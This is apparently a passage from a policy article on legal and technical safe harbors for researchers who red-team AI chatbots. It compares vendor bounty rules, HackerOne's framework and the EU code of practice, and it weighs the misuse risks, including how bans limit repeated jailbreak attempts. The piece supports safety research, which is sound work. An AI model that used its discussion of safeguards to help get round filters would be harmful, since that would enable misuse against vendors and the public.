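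Cohere, a smaller developer, was more permissive in 2024. It allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API if testers immediately reported any outputs that broke its rules, though it made no explicit legal promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Later policies from OpenAI and Anthropic do little to change that.

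### HackerOne's standard promise

Companies can also adopt a safe harbor written by another organization. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for customers of its bug bounty platform. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.

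HackerOne's framework covers safety as well as security, so researchers may test for problems such as unintended outputs and safety bypasses. HackerOne also tells companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices, and the company can't withdraw the protection retroactively. The framework is much closer to the 2024 proposal than Anthropic's policy is, although nobody has the final word if the two sides interpret best practices differently.

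HackerOne's safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. It doesn't widen the scope of the company's existing program, so a vendor could display HackerOne's badge while keeping its main chatbot out of scope. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so it is unclear how far the exemptions from the terms would protect researchers' access.

It isn't clear that any leading AI developer has adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but not as an adopter. The AI safe harbor setting was blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty program. It was also blank for the disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed that month, although HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research was switched on for that program. Anthropic may have changed the setting since. OpenAI has run its security bounty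 on a rival platform, Bugcrowd. Neither company responded when CyberScoop asked for comment on the launch.

### California and the European Union

In June 2025, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts at the governor's request, supported safe harbors for outside evaluators. The report was advice, so it didn't bind any company.

The EU went further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, prohibits "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. That wording covers lawsuits and, on a natural reading, account closures, so it includes both promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

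Evaluators keep this protection if they meet five conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk.

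Companies that sign also agree not to train their models on evaluators' prompts or the resulting outputs without permission. This would help researchers who want to repeat a study with the same questions.

The rule against retaliation probably doesn't protect everyone with an account. It appears in a passage about evaluators who get free access from the company, and it refers to "the" independent external evaluators, whom companies choose using criteria they publish themselves. An unaffiliated researcher who signs up and starts testing could argue that the rule covers her too, but that is a less natural reading.

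The chapter also covers a narrow subject, systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers tied to the most advanced models. Its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with it, and the European Commission likewise describes it as relevant to a small number of providers. A study of how a chatbot might help build a weapon could qualify, but the diet study probably wouldn't, even though it tests for a danger to children.

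Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

| Measure | Who is bound | Research covered | Does safety testing count? | Adoption by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Companies that volunteer | Good-faith research into any flaw | Yes | No full adoption found |
| OpenAI's safe harbor | OpenAI | Security and "model issues" research that follows its bounty rules | Yes, but the scope is ambiguous | OpenAI only |
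| Anthropic's bounty policy | Anthropic | Security vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks are out of scope | Anthropic only |
| California report | Nobody | Outside evaluation of advanced AI | Yes | Not applicable |
| HackerOne's framework | Customers that opt in | Good-faith AI research within the program's scope | Yes | No leading developer confirmed |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Evaluation of systemic risks, apparently by selected evaluators | Yes, for systemic risks | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, among others |

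### Could attackers claim to be researchers?

Claiming to be a researcher wouldn't be enough to qualify for the legal safe harbor. If a vendor sued, the tester would have to show that she had obeyed the law and followed the disclosure rules, which a criminal who had used a chatbot's messages to rob people couldn't do. Longpre and colleagues therefore argue that a safe harbor judged by conduct would enable no more misuse than already exists. Their argument is convincing for lawsuits, since the vendor can always wait for the facts before it sues.

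The argument is less convincing for account closures. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs the account only until he gets them, and a later ruling that he acted in bad faith can't undo that. The vendor could promise not to close accounts and still keep its filters on, but closing accounts is also a safeguard because it limits how often someone can try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a ban after 10 attempts cuts that to about 10%.

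Registration would make such a claim harder to keep up, because the vendor could call the institution named on the form, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who really worked at a university. So for pathogens, the objection is a good reason for strict checks before anyone gets a protected account. The objection is weak for diet advice or fake parcel fees, where extra attempts give an attacker almost nothing of value. Longpre and colleagues concede that others may weigh these risks differently and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

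### Does vetting bring back gatekeeping?

Strict checks raise a different objection, because they would again let someone choose which researchers to approve. Researchers wanted a safe harbor partly because vendors were making that choice. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is an example of vetting by a vendor. Accepted applicants get free access to a test version of the latest model and its filters, and up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a wide range of dangerous biology questions. In return, they accept secrecy rules, so the program would be no use to a campaign group that wants to warn parents.

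Longpre and colleagues reply that universities and nonprofits could screen applicants instead of the vendor. These institutions have less reason to protect a company's reputation, and together they can review far more applicants. Longpre and colleagues admit that this would fail if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics. They suggest letting the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the partners.

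That addresses the worry about corporate favoritism better than the worry about exclusion, because a university that would be held responsible for misuse has its own reason to turn away a controversial applicant. The appeals process the paper outlines also includes a check on whether an account belongs to a recognized research institution. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, might have failed that check, although his case is one of the paper's main examples.

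The legal safe harbor avoids the problem because it requires no vetting. To protect accounts, a vendor could vet only the people testing for the most severe harms, and decide whether to protect everyone else based on what they did. The EU code leaves room for something similar, since a company can set stricter criteria for evaluators who use a model with few safeguards than for those who test the released version.

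### What a vendor can't waive

A company's safe harbor wouldn't protect a tester who creates child sexual abuse material, because a company can't authorize a crime. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments deal with illegal content through legislation, or at least a policy of not prosecuting good-faith researchers. The UK's plan to authorize selected testers does part of this.

A vendor's promise can still matter in some criminal cases, because US anti-hacking law lets the owner of a system authorize access to it. GitHub's bug bounty terms, for example, classify research that follows its policy as "authorized" conduct under the anti-hacking and copyright-lock statutes. GitHub also promises not to report good-faith violations to the police. If an AI vendor used the same wording for jailbreaks, a prosecutor would find it harder to argue that the tester accessed the system without authorization.

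A safe harbor also wouldn't remove other people's rights. A film studio could object to copied stills, and a person whose home address a tester published could complain. Companies that adopt HackerOne's safe harbor promise to support researchers against outside claims. That support might help a tester show that her work was authorized, but the person whose address she published never agreed to it. Longpre and colleagues also wrote their proposal for US law, so a tester elsewhere might need different protection.

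### Limits set by contract

Together, the legal and technical safe harbors would lift most of the limits in the terms of service. The consumer group could send its forty diet questions without worrying that the vendor would sue or close its accounts. If the exemption covered automated querying, the group could also run its 400 trials on the app with a script instead of typing them. Clear disclosure rules would also help researchers share their findings after the test. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who told only close contacts what they had found because they didn't know what they could safely publish.

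A tester would still sometimes need promises from more than one company. If she tests a shop's chatbot built on Claude, the shop can waive its own terms but not Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic can't waive the shop's terms. A non-disclosure agreement she signed for earlier work would also remain in force unless the vendor released her from it.

### Limits set by law

The legal safe harbor would remove the risk that the vendor would sue a tester, including under the anti-hacking statute. Whether it protects against defamation claims would depend on the wording, because some promises cover testing and reporting a flaw but may not cover everything a tester later writes about the company. The bans on certain content would still apply, and third parties could still sue.

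Congress could protect researchers more broadly than vendors can, because a statute could also cover companies that refuse to promise any protection. Testers most need protection when studying those companies' products. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but doesn't yet do the same for AI safety research.

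### Limits set by access

A safe harbor lets a tester keep her account open but gives her no more access than an ordinary user has. She could run longer studies with more trials and measure the failure rate on her own prompts more precisely, but those trials would not measure how often the model fails for real users.

The EU code is an exception because it combines protection with deeper access. Selected evaluators get free use of the most capable released version, its chain of thought if there is one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can decline if it considers the model about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. Longpre and colleagues treat a technical safe harbor as a precondition for broader access, not a replacement for it.

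### Limits on severity

With a safe harbor, testers who chose mild harms out of fear of the vendor could try more severe ones. The consumer group, for example, could add bank impersonation to its scam study, though it would still refuse to send the messages to strangers.

Some fear would remain even with both promises in place, because a safe harbor does not oblige a company to hire its critics. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned that researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

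More protection could also lead to more dangerous material being held by people who can't store it safely. A small group with a protected account might save working instructions for a toxin on an unencrypted laptop. Vendors could reduce this risk by protecting tests for such harms only if the tester stops at the first clear evidence of a failure, as OpenAI and Anthropic already require for some security flaws.
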